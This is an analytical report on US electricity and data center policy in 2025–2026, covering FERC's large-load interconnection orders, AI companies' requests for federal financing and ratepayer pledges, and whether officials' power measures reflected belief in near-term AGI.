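FERC missed Wright's deadline by seven weeks. Holland & Knight's *FERC to Act on Large Load Interconnection Docket in June* (2026) reports that on April 16 the commission promised to act by the end of June. On June 18, FERC issued separate orders to the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction. The orders gave the operators and their transmission owners 60 days to justify their existing rules or say how they would change them, and 30 days to report on how they would secure enough generation. The reporting requirement partly addressed the legislators' question.

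The orders cover five subjects:

- how operators process and study requests to serve large loads
- how to keep the costs from falling on other customers
- how to treat data centers with their own generation
- new kinds of service for loads that can reduce their use
- how to study power plants together with large loads nearby

FERC suggested a threshold of 50 megawatts instead of 20. It also told PJM to avoid disrupting existing commercial arrangements and to give companies time to finish nearly complete agreements.

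FERC said the regions differ too much for a single solution to be the most efficient one at present. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026) reports that FERC also found that an ordinary rulemaking would be too inefficient. Bloomberg Government's *Possible Data Center Rules Evoke Tension Over State Jurisdiction* (2025) reports that PJM had warned that a dispute over jurisdiction would lead to "protracted litigation". Analysts quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026) thought the June orders would also shield FERC from such lawsuits for now.

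A data center usually gets its power through a utility or another supplier, which buys transmission service on its behalf. FERC already regulates that service, so it can change the terms to affect how quickly a data center gets power without claiming to regulate the retail customer's connection.

But each region will have its own rules, and the orders don't apply in most of the Southeast and much of the West, which have no regional operator. These areas include Memphis, the home of Colossus 2. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, judged that FERC had stopped short of what the administration wanted but had put the operators on a "short leash". Howland (2026) reported in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* that Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed. Wright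 still praised the outcome in a statement from the Department of Energy (2026).

### PJM's setback and the November filings

On October 9, FERC rejected most of a plan from PJM, the grid operator with the fastest-growing data center load. PJM had proposed curtailing large loads that lacked matching new generation. FERC found that this intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). A year earlier, states had accused FERC of similar overreach.

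Developers without their own power plants avoided a rule that would have singled them out for power cuts. But PJM still has to find electricity for them, and it now has one fewer way to cope with a shortage. The decision is also a bad sign for OpenAI's national interest designation. If treating loads differently based on whether they bring new generation looks discriminatory, doing so because they serve AI could be harder to defend.

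On November 16, PJM filed another, broader proposal to study requests from power plants and large loads together in a single one-year review. Other operators proposed rules on flexible loads, new generation and cost transparency (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, counted five filings by November 19, and Gayed (2026), in the investor newsletter *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*, later counted six. FERC normally has 60 days to act on such filings, so the first decisions are likely around mid-January 2027.

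In the most recent decision, FERC approved faster grid connection studies for power plant projects totaling about 125 GW in the region run by MISO, which includes much of the Midwest (Howland, *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*, November 23, 2026). That should help with electricity supply, but it won't shorten the wait for a data center's own connection.

Earlier reforms suggest new rules take years to have an effect. Almost three years after FERC's 2023 overhaul of the rules for connecting power plants, the industry group Advanced Energy United saw significant progress but no evidence yet that grid operators were processing requests faster (Howland 2026, *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform*).

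### What the companies got, and when

| Request | Company | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard national rules | OpenAI | Not adopted; six regional processes instead |
| Faster connection for flexible loads | OpenAI; Anthropic, July 2025 | FERC told operators to develop or justify services for them; no 60-day limit |
| Fast track for projects of national importance | OpenAI; Anthropic, July 2025 | Not among the five subjects of the June orders |
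| Joint treatment of data centers and nearby power plants | Google, OpenAI | Among the five subjects; PJM proposes a one-year review, compared with Google's 90 days |
| A threshold well above 20 megawatts | Meta | FERC suggested 50; Meta wanted 75 |
| No uniform national rule | Meta | Adopted, at least for now |

Meta got closer to what it wanted than OpenAI did, but this is weak evidence of Meta's influence because most states and several grid operators also opposed a national rule.

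Timing mattered as much to Anthropic as content. Its schedule called for the main permits by June 2026, but the grid connection isn't needed until the data center opens in early 2028. The new rules look unlikely to deliver a connection by then. If FERC accepted PJM's plan in January 2027 and PJM began its first review immediately, a developer would have the results in January 2028. It would then have to wait for any upgrades, including scarce transformers. A cautious developer that waited for the results before starting its two years of construction would open around the beginning of 2030.

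Wright's original schedule would have suited Anthropic much better. If FERC had issued a final rule on April 30, 2026, a 60-day study could have produced an answer by the end of June, the month given in Anthropic's calendar. That assumes operators could have applied the rule the day FERC issued it, which was never likely.

SPP, which covers much of the Great Plains, moved sooner than the other regions. FERC approved a special study process for large loads there in January 2026 and a further conditional service in June, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026). A developer in SPP could have used the study process within Anthropic's timetable. In the other five regions, a site that opens in 2028 will probably depend on an agreement its developer reached under the old rules, or on its own generators.

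## What became of the requests for public money, and who agreed to pay?

OpenAI proposed federal guarantees and tax credits in 2025, but its data centers are not known to have received either. Federal money went to power plants and transmission lines instead. By 2026 the AI companies were promising to keep the cost of their electricity off household bills.

### What the companies asked for

OpenAI made its broadest request in January 2025. It argued that private markets alone might not pay for all the AI infrastructure the country needed, and called for "federal backstops for high-value AI public works", including purchase commitments and credit enhancements. In a purchase commitment, the government promises to buy something, such as the electricity from a new power plant, so lenders know the plant will have a customer. A credit enhancement, such as a guarantee, makes a loan safer for the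 lender.

| Date | Company | Request | Who would get the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | OpenAI | Purchase commitments and credit enhancements | Builders of AI infrastructure, including power plants |
| Mar 2025 | OpenAI | A sovereign wealth fund (an investment fund owned by the government), guarantees and tax credits | Builders of AI infrastructure |
| July 2025 | Anthropic | Loans, loan guarantees and government reserves of grid components | Mainly manufacturers of grid equipment |
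| Oct 2025 | OpenAI | A wider manufacturing tax credit | Makers of chip supplies, grid components and AI servers; owners of AI data centers |
| Oct 2025 | OpenAI | Grants, cost-sharing, loans and loan guarantees | Manufacturers and developers of transmission lines |
| Oct 2025 | OpenAI | A strategic reserve of copper, aluminum, rare earths and chip materials | Domestic producers and their customers |

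The tax credit could have been worth the most. The Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit pays companies back part of what they spend on chip factories. Congress had raised it from 25 to 35 percent in July 2025. Lehane asked the White House to work with Congress on extending it to AI data centers. He put planned investment in Stargate at more than $400 billion over three years. If all of that had qualified, the credit would have come to $140 billion, some of which would have gone to the partners who own Stargate sites. The real amount would have been smaller, because the credit does not cover every cost and excludes projects that start construction after 2026.

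### How a guarantee lowers the cost of borrowing

Suppose a company wants to borrow $10 billion for a year. Lenders could earn 4 percent on government bonds without any risk. They think the company has a 5 percent chance of defaulting, in which case they would recover only $4 billion. To do as well on average as they would with bonds, they have to charge about 7.4 percent:

- 95% × $10.74 billion + 5% × $4 billion = $10.4 billion

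If the government guarantees the loan, the lenders can't lose, so they can accept 4 percent. The company saves about $340 million in interest. Usually the government pays nothing, but after a default it would owe the lenders $10.4 billion and recover $4 billion. A 5 percent chance of losing $6.4 billion costs taxpayers $320 million on average. That equals the company's average saving, because the company pays the interest only if it doesn't default. The guarantee moves the risk to taxpayers without reducing it.

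Real lenders also charge extra when they find a risk hard to judge, and few have experience with data centers this large. So a guarantee can save the borrower more than it costs the government on average, which is the best economic argument for offering one. But lenders with a guarantee have less reason to check whether the project makes sense. A government can charge a fee to cover the risk, but OpenAI did not discuss such a fee in January.

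### The backstop dispute of November 2025

On November 5, nine days after Lehane's letter, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", as Tangermann reports in *Trump Admin Says It’s Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*. She thought guarantees could "really drop the cost of the financing", according to Stocktwits' *No Federal Bailout for AI, Says David Sacks*.

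She retracted the remark the same day. *Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI* quotes her LinkedIn post, which said that the company was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point".

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, answered on November 6 that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He said the country had at least five major developers of frontier models, so if one failed, others would take its place. He offered to make permitting and power generation easier, and wanted fast construction without raising residential electricity rates.

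Altman then wrote in a long post, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers," according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He said the only loan guarantees OpenAI had discussed were for chip factories. He also suggested that governments might build and own AI infrastructure, provided they kept the profits, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis.

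Altman's denial fits the October letter, in which Lehane asked for guarantees for manufacturers but not for data centers. It is harder to reconcile with the January blueprint, which called for backstops for AI infrastructure without excluding data centers. OpenAI may have been thinking mainly of power plants, the only example it gave of what the money would build. Still, the company itself used the word "backstop," and Friar correctly described what a credit enhancement does.

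The denial also did not rule out the tax credit, and Tom's Hardware noted that OpenAI had just proposed making AI data centers eligible for manufacturing incentives. A guarantee costs the government money only when a borrower defaults, whereas a tax credit costs money on every project, including the profitable ones. The credit is consistent with Altman's stated opposition to officials picking winners, because any company that builds can claim it.

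Sacks ruled out a bailout, which rescues a company after it fails, but Friar had described a guarantee, which is agreed in advance to make borrowing cheaper. Senator Elizabeth Warren thought one could lead to the other. Citing Lehane's letter, she wrote to OpenAI that she feared it was "laying the groundwork for government guarantees". On November 18 she also questioned Sacks and Kratsios, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025).

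She argued that companies can borrow so much that the government has to rescue them to protect the economy, whatever it said beforehand. Having five developers offers little protection if they depend on the same lenders and suppliers, because the failure of one could then hurt the rest.

### Which financial requests did the government grant?

Trump's July 2025 order on data centers comes closest to matching the January request. It allowed financial support to include agreements to buy a project's output, but it provided no new money, and no such agreement with OpenAI is known.

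On February 3, 2025, Trump ordered his officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund. OpenAI proposed one more than five weeks later, so its proposal can't have given him the idea. Congress is not known to have extended the manufacturing credit to data centers.

Loan requests were more successful when the money was for electricity. In October 2025, the Energy Department guaranteed $1.6 billion in loans to the utility American Electric Power to rebuild transmission lines, 11 days before Lehane asked for more support of this kind. In November, the department lent Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's electricity. AI companies benefit from both loans, but it was the utilities that applied for them, through a two-decade-old loan program.

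Lehane credited the administration with already working on a $1 billion critical minerals reserve and asked for a larger one for AI. Anthropic proposed a reserve of transformers and turbines, which has had no known federal counterpart since Trump revoked Biden's order.

OpenAI eventually found a private guarantor. In August 2026 it announced a data center in Ohio with a $105 billion guarantee from the chipmaker Nvidia, according to a headline on Slashdot's *OpenAI Responds to US Midterm Elections With New Commitment to Communities* (2026). Nvidia has a commercial reason to take the risk because it sells the chips used in data centers. If the project fails, Nvidia's shareholders lose money before taxpayers do, although Warren's worry about companies that depend on one another applies here too.

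### Why paying your own bill may not be enough

By early 2026, the argument about money had moved to household electricity bills. Anthropic explained that data centers can raise these bills because utilities may spread the cost of new power lines and substations among all their customers, and because extra demand can push up the market price of power.

A data center can pay its whole bill and still make electricity more expensive for everyone else. Suppose a region's customers buy 100,000 megawatt-hours at $50 each, for $5 million. A data center then buys another 5,000, and the price rises to $55. The data center pays $275,000, but the other customers pay $5.5 million, which is $500,000 more than before. To spare them that cost, someone has to add supply by the time the data center opens, or compensate them.

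Microsoft promised in January to cover the power costs of its data centers. OpenAI promised a week later that every Stargate site would "pay its own way", either by funding new power plants, storage and transmission or by covering the grid upgrades the site required, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026). Under the plans described in OpenAI's *Stargate Community*, the company's partner SB Energy would build generation and storage for most of the power used at the site in Milam County, Texas. The Michigan project would draw on the local utility's existing plants and pay for a new battery.

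Anthropic went further in February. It promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centers needed and to bring new generation online to match their demand. Until that generation was ready, the company would estimate how much its demand had raised prices and cover the increase. In the example above, it would owe the $500,000 as well as its own bill. Economists would have to estimate what the price would have been without the data center, which leaves room for dispute.

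The promise directly covered only data centers that Anthropic develops with partners for its own use. For capacity leased in existing data centers, the company was still "exploring further ways" to deal with its effect on prices. Anthropic's share of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 probably falls into this second group.

### The White House pledge

Trump announced a national version in his State of the Union address, and seven companies signed it at the White House on March 4, 2026. They were Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Anthropic was not among them.

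Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), the companies agreed to:

- build, bring or buy new power supply for their data centers, and pay its full cost
- pay for all the grid upgrades that the data centers require
- negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay them even for electricity they don't use
- hire and train local workers
- help keep the grid reliable, where possible by sharing backup generators during shortages

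The promise to pay for unused power matters because utilities recover the cost of equipment over decades. If a utility builds a $300 million line for a data center and recovers the cost evenly over 30 years, a data center that closes after five years leaves other customers to pay the remaining $250 million. The companies did not agree on how long they would keep paying, so how well other customers are protected depends on each company's contract.

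The pledge is not legally binding. Trump (2026) declared in *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* that the pledge's commitments carry out national policy, but he set no penalty for breaking them and assigned no agency to check compliance. The companies also negotiate their rates "voluntarily".

It had another weakness, as *The White House’s next AI energy pledge targets the utilities* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out in July. Utilities and state regulators, not technology companies, set household electricity rates. A company can offer to pay for a power line, but regulators decide how to divide the rest of the utility's costs.

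On July 23, Trump added 55 utilities, 106 energy cooperatives, 28 data center developers and 23 governors to his ratepayer pledge, according to NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities*. All the governors were Republicans. The Democratic governors of Pennsylvania and Maryland said the White House had not invited them, although both states are in PJM's region.

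The White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026) claims that the pledge now covers 80 percent of the electricity delivered to homes and businesses, a figure that measures its reach rather than its effect on bills. The White House also lists savings, including at least $1.4 billion over 15 years for customers of the Indiana utility NiSource and a freeze on base rates in Georgia through 2029. Base rates leave out fuel and some other costs, so a Georgia household's total bill can still rise.

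The pledge probably didn't cause such deals. Latitude Media reports that the pledge's terms largely match special rates for large users that 25 utilities had already introduced or proposed. Those rates bind a data center once regulators approve them. The pledge adds little in states that have such rates, and it can't force a company to pay in the other states.

*Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak and Daly, 2026) describes several attempts to make the promises binding. Florida passed a law in May meant to stop utilities from passing data centers' energy costs on to homes and small businesses. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a bipartisan bill that would make data centers pay for grid upgrades. But in California, the industry was opposing a consumer protection bill. Matthew Freedman, a lawyer for a consumer group there, said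 companies that had signed the pledge were fighting state efforts to hold them to it.

Trump told the gathering that household bills would "actually come down" because data centers would have power left over for the grid. The consulting firm ICF instead expected growing demand to raise monthly bills by 15 to 40 percent by 2030.

### OpenAI's community compact

In November 2026, voters backed restrictions on data centers or rejected proposals to help them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’* (Sataua, 2026). Two days later, OpenAI published a National Community Compact and a policy blueprint for data centers, which it now called compute campuses.

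Lehane presented the compact as an answer to the vote, writing that the company needed "to listen and respond with concrete action". Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact* that OpenAI also said it had been working on the pledges before the election. OpenAI's earlier announcements support this. In August, it promised a local compact and yearly reports for its Ohio project, part of which is on the Energy Department's Portsmouth site.

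Every future campus that OpenAI owns and operates is to have its own compact, shaped by residents. OpenAI committed to these terms for all of them:

- It will pay the full cost of its electricity and the infrastructure to deliver it.
- Before major spending begins, it will provide financial assurances to protect other customers if it delays, shrinks or cancels the project.
- It will publish each site's water and electricity use, construction plans and independent noise studies.
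- It will not use nondisclosure agreements with public officials, except to protect security information, trade secrets and other sensitive business information.
- It will publish the number of jobs it expects to create and report every year on hiring.

The financial assurances are the most valuable of these, because they can protect customers even if OpenAI runs out of money. Most of the other terms depend on the company keeping its promises, unless a local compact is a contract that the community can enforce. The words "owns and operates" also exclude a lot, including the data center that drew protests in Saline, Michigan, which Related Digital is developing for Oracle and OpenAI.

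OpenAI has already offered money to some communities. It says it has committed $80 million beyond its taxes to Effingham County, Georgia, including $4.8 million for free school meals for all 14,000 students. The $80 million is about a quarter of one percent of the cost of OpenAI's campus there, which TechRadar puts at $30 billion.

CBINEWS's *OpenAI给数据中心立规矩* (2026) reports that OpenAI's blueprint asked lawmakers to make data center developers pay their power costs, to limit nondisclosure agreements, and to reward AI companies that use less power when the grid is under strain. In January 2025, OpenAI had wanted the government to share the cost of AI infrastructure. The change is partly self-interested, because OpenAI had promised to pay and a law would remove the advantage of any rival that had not.

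Allen Adamson, a brand strategist, told Sataua that "a campus implies a university, not a warehouse". OpenAI justified the new name by arguing that a campus creates lasting work because companies keep replacing the equipment inside. But the number of permanent jobs is often small. The Energy Department expects 600 at Paducah.

### AGI, China and the neighbors

The companies barely mention AGI in their case to the public. In its February promise, Anthropic cites competitiveness and national security instead. OpenAI still mentions AGI when it describes its purpose. In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in April, OpenAI says Stargate exists to deliver "the benefits of AGI", but gives growing customer demand as the reason to build quickly. OpenAI (2026) also mentions AGI in the mission statement that opens its June policy agenda.

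By November, even that was missing from the opening of OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*, which argues that more computing will make AI cheaper and available to more people. OpenAI also gave staying at the forefront of the technology as a reason, without naming China there. The White House's pledge documents also refer to American leadership and dominance without mentioning China or AGI. In July, Trump mostly emphasized local benefits, telling governors and executives that towns with data centers would be "rich".

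A forecast of when AGI will arrive gives people who live next to a proposed site little reason to accept it. The benefits of AGI would reach people everywhere, but the noise and construction stay in one town, so residents can hope for the benefits and still want the building somewhere else. The forecast may even make them more hostile. Boak and Daly link public resistance partly to fears that AI will take millions of jobs, and a company's prediction of AI as capable as a Nobel laureate within two years would make those fears more reasonable.

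But Anthropic first stopped using its timeline to ask for power in July 2025, six months before the companies began making promises about household bills, so concern about those bills probably doesn't explain the change. In 2026, Anthropic was open with the public about its expectations but did not use them to ask anyone to accept a data center.

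## Did officials act because they believed the timelines?

Trump administration officials, who took most of the measures, probably did not act because they believed the timelines. Some of Biden's officials did expect AGI within years, and one of them explained Biden's order on federal sites with a forecast of how much power training would need by a given date. Trump's officials mainly cited competition with China, and two of his AI advisers dismissed the idea that AGI was near. The White House became alarmed about advanced AI only in 2026, when the main power measures were already under way.

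### What would count as evidence

Officials' public reasons may not be their real ones. An official who privately expects AGI in 2027 might still talk about China because it is easier to explain to Congress. Others might repeat a forecast they doubt to please a company. Their actions are therefore useful evidence too. An official who believed a forecast of powerful AI would probably want to test the new models, protect them from theft and keep the best chips away from rivals, as well as supply power. If officials granted only the requests for power, they may well have had another reason.

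When officials formed their beliefs matters too, because a belief formed in 2026 can't have caused an order signed in 2025. The texts of the 2025 measures offer little evidence of what officials believed. None mentions AGI, and Biden originally set the deadline that best fits Anthropic's forecast, the end of 2027.

### Biden's officials and the 5 GW forecast

Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, came closest to endorsing a short timeline. The New York Times published his interview with Ezra Klein, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, on March 4, 2025, two days before Anthropic wrote to OSTP. When Klein spoke of a transformative technology arriving in two to three years, Buchanan did not dispute it. He said his team had been "building a foundation for something that was coming" and would arrive after they left office. He thought it reasonable to "draw the lines on the graph" and conclude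 that the technology would arrive soon, but not yet have a detailed plan for 2027 or 2028.

In that passage, he defended only chip controls, which he said would buy time, and the AI Safety Institute. He did not mention power plants there, so the interview shows what he believed but not that this belief led to the order on federal sites.

Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology and national security policy in the Biden White House, explained the order by saying that leading developers would want training data centers of up to 5 GW "by around 2028", according to PBS's *Biden signs executive order that seeks to grow artificial intelligence infrastructure*. He said that deploying AI widely would also require a broader network of data centers around the country.

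Chhabra's prediction is the best example of an official using a forecast with a specific date to justify a power measure, but it was about what companies would want to build, not what their AI would be able to do. Even officials who thought the companies were wrong about AGI could plan for 5 GW sites, because the companies had the money to build them.

Chhabra's forecast also makes it harder to tell who influenced whom. OpenAI had shown officials the 5 GW figure in September 2024, and Anthropic's July 2025 report gave the same date for a 5 GW training run as Chhabra had six months earlier. The report also divided the problem the same way, into a few giant training sites and a national network for inference. Companies, officials and think tanks were evidently using the same few estimates.

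Other Biden officials gave reasons that would hold without AGI. Navtej Dhillon, deputy director of the White House's economic council, warned against once again "letting critical technologies go overseas" and named China as a possible competitor, SpaceDaily reported. Biden called AI infrastructure a national security imperative in the White House's *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order* (2025), and argued that domestic data centers would help keep powerful systems from adversaries. In April, Turk (2025), Biden's former deputy energy secretary, told a House committee that the United States should host as many AI data centers as possible, especially those for training advanced models.

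Still, belief in a short timeline would explain parts of Biden's order that jobs and competition don't. The order singled out data centers capable of producing frontier models and required developers to protect model weights and help the government assess risks. An administration that wanted only investment would have had little reason to add those conditions.

### What Trump's officials said

Energy Secretary Chris Wright gave a loose timeline of his own on February 28, 2025, six days before Anthropic's letter. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, he said that AI was "hitting critical mass" and would change the world "in the next several years", according to WPLN's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*. He also compared the AI race with the laboratory's wartime origins, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. He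 repeated the comparison in July, The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* reported.

The original Manhattan Project had a definite product, and finishing second could have been disastrous. If Wright thought of AI in the same way, he may have believed in something like AGI. But he never said what the finish line was, and many technologies have changed the world in several years without matching human experts. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* quotes him as saying that to win the AI race, the country must first "unleash our energy dominance", which was already his general energy policy. The department's data center website, *Powering America's AI Future*, says the country that leads in AI will control technological progress, economic development and military power.

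The views of Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, matter more because the companies addressed their submissions to his office. In CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), a week after the plan's release, he said its overarching theme was that America had to win the AI race, and that electricity and data centers were the key ingredient. His main example of losing was Huawei, the Chinese company whose telecommunications equipment he had tried to talk other governments out of buying during Trump's first term. He wanted the world to run on American chips and models, and competing for those customers matters whether or not AGI is close.

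Kratsios accused the Biden administration of being "manically obsessed with existential risk". He did want the government to test models for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, but as one of about 90 tasks.

David Sacks, who shared responsibility for producing the plan with Kratsios and the national security adviser, was blunter. Less than three weeks after its release, he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" and described AGI as overhyped (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*). Sacks argued that those narratives had assumed one model would start improving itself and leave its competitors behind. In fact, the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another, and they still needed people to set their goals and check their work.

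The close competition is evidence against one company gaining a large lead. It is much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, since several companies could reach it within months of each other.

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong". *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* quotes his post and objects that people who say this often mean only that AGI won't come in the very near future, then make policy as if it were decades away. Krishnan's verdict looks premature now that AI is at Nobel level in mathematics.

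| Date | Official | On near-term AGI | Reason given for more power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | Tarun Chhabra (Biden) | None reported | 5 GW training sites by around 2028 |
| Jan 2025 | Navtej Dhillon (Biden) | None reported | Keeping critical technology from moving overseas |
| Feb 2025 | Chris Wright (Trump) | AI will change the world "in the next several years" | Winning the AI race |
| Mar 2025 | Ben Buchanan (formerly Biden) | Accepted it | None in the passage quoted |
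| July 2025 | Michael Kratsios (Trump) | Criticized the focus on existential risk | Winning the AI race |
| Aug 2025 | David Sacks (Trump) | "Overhyped" | None in this post |
| 2025 | Sriram Krishnan (Trump) | "Effectively proven wrong" | None in this post |

Sacks wrote after the July measures, so his post doesn't prove what he believed while officials were drafting them. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. An essay from that month, *GPT-5*, expressed concern that the botched launch would give Washington the false impression that progress toward AGI had stalled. Krishnan's "now" may also mean he once took the idea more seriously. *AI 2027* is a widely read scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027. Marcus writes in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Krishnan was angry when one of its authors pushed back the date. Vice President JD Vance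 had mentioned the scenario too, so White House officials had certainly heard of short timelines.

But in October, more than two months after Sacks's post, Wright proposed the most ambitious measure of the year, the national rule for connecting large loads. If belief in AGI had been driving the power measures, officials should have lost some enthusiasm for them as the belief weakened.

### The other half of Anthropic's letter

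In its March letter, Anthropic used the same forecast, that powerful AI could arrive as soon as late 2026, to support requests for both power and restraint, so the two kinds of request can be compared. It argued that the country needed electricity to build this AI, and also needed to test it, protect it and slow down the country's rivals.

| Anthropic's request, March 2025 | Position by the end of July 2025 |
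|---|---|
| Faster permits and use of federal property | Adopted |
| 50 additional gigawatts by 2027 | Not adopted |
| Export controls on Nvidia's H20 chip | A license was required, but officials were letting sales to China go ahead |
| Tighter limits on chip exports to countries that might pass them to China | Officials had rescinded the rule Anthropic wanted to tighten |
| More resources for export enforcement | The Action Plan supported stronger enforcement |
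| Keep the AI Safety Institute and expand testing | Kept under a new name, with more emphasis on measurement standards |
| Make foreign AI development a top intelligence priority | The plan called for monitoring China's leading labs |
| New security standards for AI companies' data centers | The plan focused on secure data centers for defense and intelligence agencies |

The most revealing case is the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for sale to China. Anthropic told OSTP that the H20 was worse than the more powerful H100 for initial training but excelled at generating text, which reinforcement learning requires in large amounts. China already had plenty of electricity but was short of chips. If officials were trying to reach powerful AI before China, refusing to sell it chips would have been at least as useful as building American power plants, and much quicker.

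Kratsios replied that the sales were not a "free-for-all", since the government would review every license application. He said the highest-end chips would stay under control. On Chinese companies using data centers abroad, he worried about large training runs, not small inference runs for a Chinese app. The two are hard to separate if Anthropic was right that generating text has become part of training.

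An official could believe in short timelines and still disagree with Anthropic about chips. The official might think that selling older chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers, or that powerful AI will not be very dangerous. The rest of the table is also mixed, because officials kept some testing and wanted better intelligence on China. So the comparison doesn't prove that they rejected the forecast. But most of what they turned down was restrictions on selling American technology, as we would expect if they wanted to win a market.

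The Biden administration restricted chip exports, created the AI Safety Institute and offered federal land for data centers. Together, these policies suggest more strongly than Trump's that officials expected something big. In The Ringer's *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology* (2026), Dean Ball, who worked on the Action Plan, similarly said Biden's team had been "putting the scaffolding in place" for serious regulation, though he thought people sometimes exaggerated how much it had regulated. Trump's team dismantled much of this while keeping the push for infrastructure.

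### What else explains the power measures?

Trump declared a national energy emergency on January 20, 2025, 45 days before Anthropic's letter. He had already promised to increase energy production, and AI was another reason to do so. The action plan wasn't a response to the companies either. Kratsios recalled that he and his colleagues had worked during the transition on the order that commissioned it.

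Private investment gave officials a second reason to act. Kratsios said the head of the company building the Stargate site in Texas had told him that his biggest problem was finding electricians, and that he was flying them in from more than 40 states. An official could conclude from this that the industry needed help without relying on a forecast of AGI.

Ball provides the most direct evidence of what influenced the plan. He was its organizing author and "held the pen", which meant he decided between conflicting comments from different agencies. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he says some public comments made specific, practical points about data center power that were "enormously useful" in getting him up to speed. So the request for comments affected the plan, at least by educating the person who wrote it.

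Ball did not say who had written those comments. Anthropic's energy requests in March were fairly general and Google's took up two paragraphs, so the most useful comments may have come from someone else. Ball had done most of his research before he joined the White House. The plan was about 75 percent similar to its final form by late April, some six weeks after the comment period closed. OpenAI's letter to the Energy Department and Anthropic's July report came too late to shape most of the plan.

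He wanted to "turn down the volume" on federal land, one of Anthropic's main ideas, because he didn't think a shortage of land was holding data centers back. He also worried that with the government as landlord, a later administration could add whatever conditions it liked to the leases. Both objections were practical, and neither depended on when AGI would arrive.

A forecast for 2027 would also have counted for little in the daily work that Ball describes. He put the White House chief of staff's planning horizon at about ten days. He also found the White House a poor place to develop new ideas, so people had to arrive with "ideas fully baked", which favors a finished proposal over a prediction.

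Think tanks had proposals ready, and some of them started from AGI. Lawfare published an interview about a three-part series, by two researchers it identifies as Arnab and Tim, on the policies needed to ensure that "AGI is invented in the USA". Ball describes IFP's Tim Fist as enthusiastic about federal land and says he wanted to attach cybersecurity guarantees to the leases. AGI timelines can therefore influence policy indirectly. Someone who expects AGI soon might work out how to build transmission lines faster, and an official with no view on AGI might adopt the idea because he wants transmission lines. The same could be true of measures that Trump's officials carried over from Biden's. Such influence is real but very hard to measure, because most of the proposals also make sense without AGI.

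### Is AGI talk a lobbying device?

Critics accuse the companies of using AGI to get what they want from government, but disagree about what the companies want. *The AGI Mythology*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all arguments". It describes the government under both Biden and Trump as the companies' "chief enabler", willing to use investment, executive power and a lack of regulation to push them ahead. It also argues that the supposed race to AGI gives officials an excuse to ignore the harm AI is already doing.

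Sacks made nearly the opposite accusation. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes him describing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", in which companies frighten officials into writing rules that only big companies can afford to follow. Vance had hinted at the same motive in a February 2025 speech in Paris.

Anthropic's letter could fit either accusation, because it asked for both help and rules. The company's answer to critics is that it was also willing to accept rules itself. It told OSTP that "developers like Anthropic" should have to test their models if evidence showed critical national security risks. It also volunteered that its latest model had become worryingly better at supporting some aspects of biological weapons development, which a sales pitch would not usually mention. Anthropic has since given investors a similar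 warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked prospectus, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

A company's prospectus warnings and its support for testing rules and chip controls are not conclusive evidence that it believes its AGI forecasts. Lawyers list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, testing rules would burden smaller rivals more, and chip controls mainly hurt Chinese rivals. A company can also sincerely believe a forecast that serves its interests.

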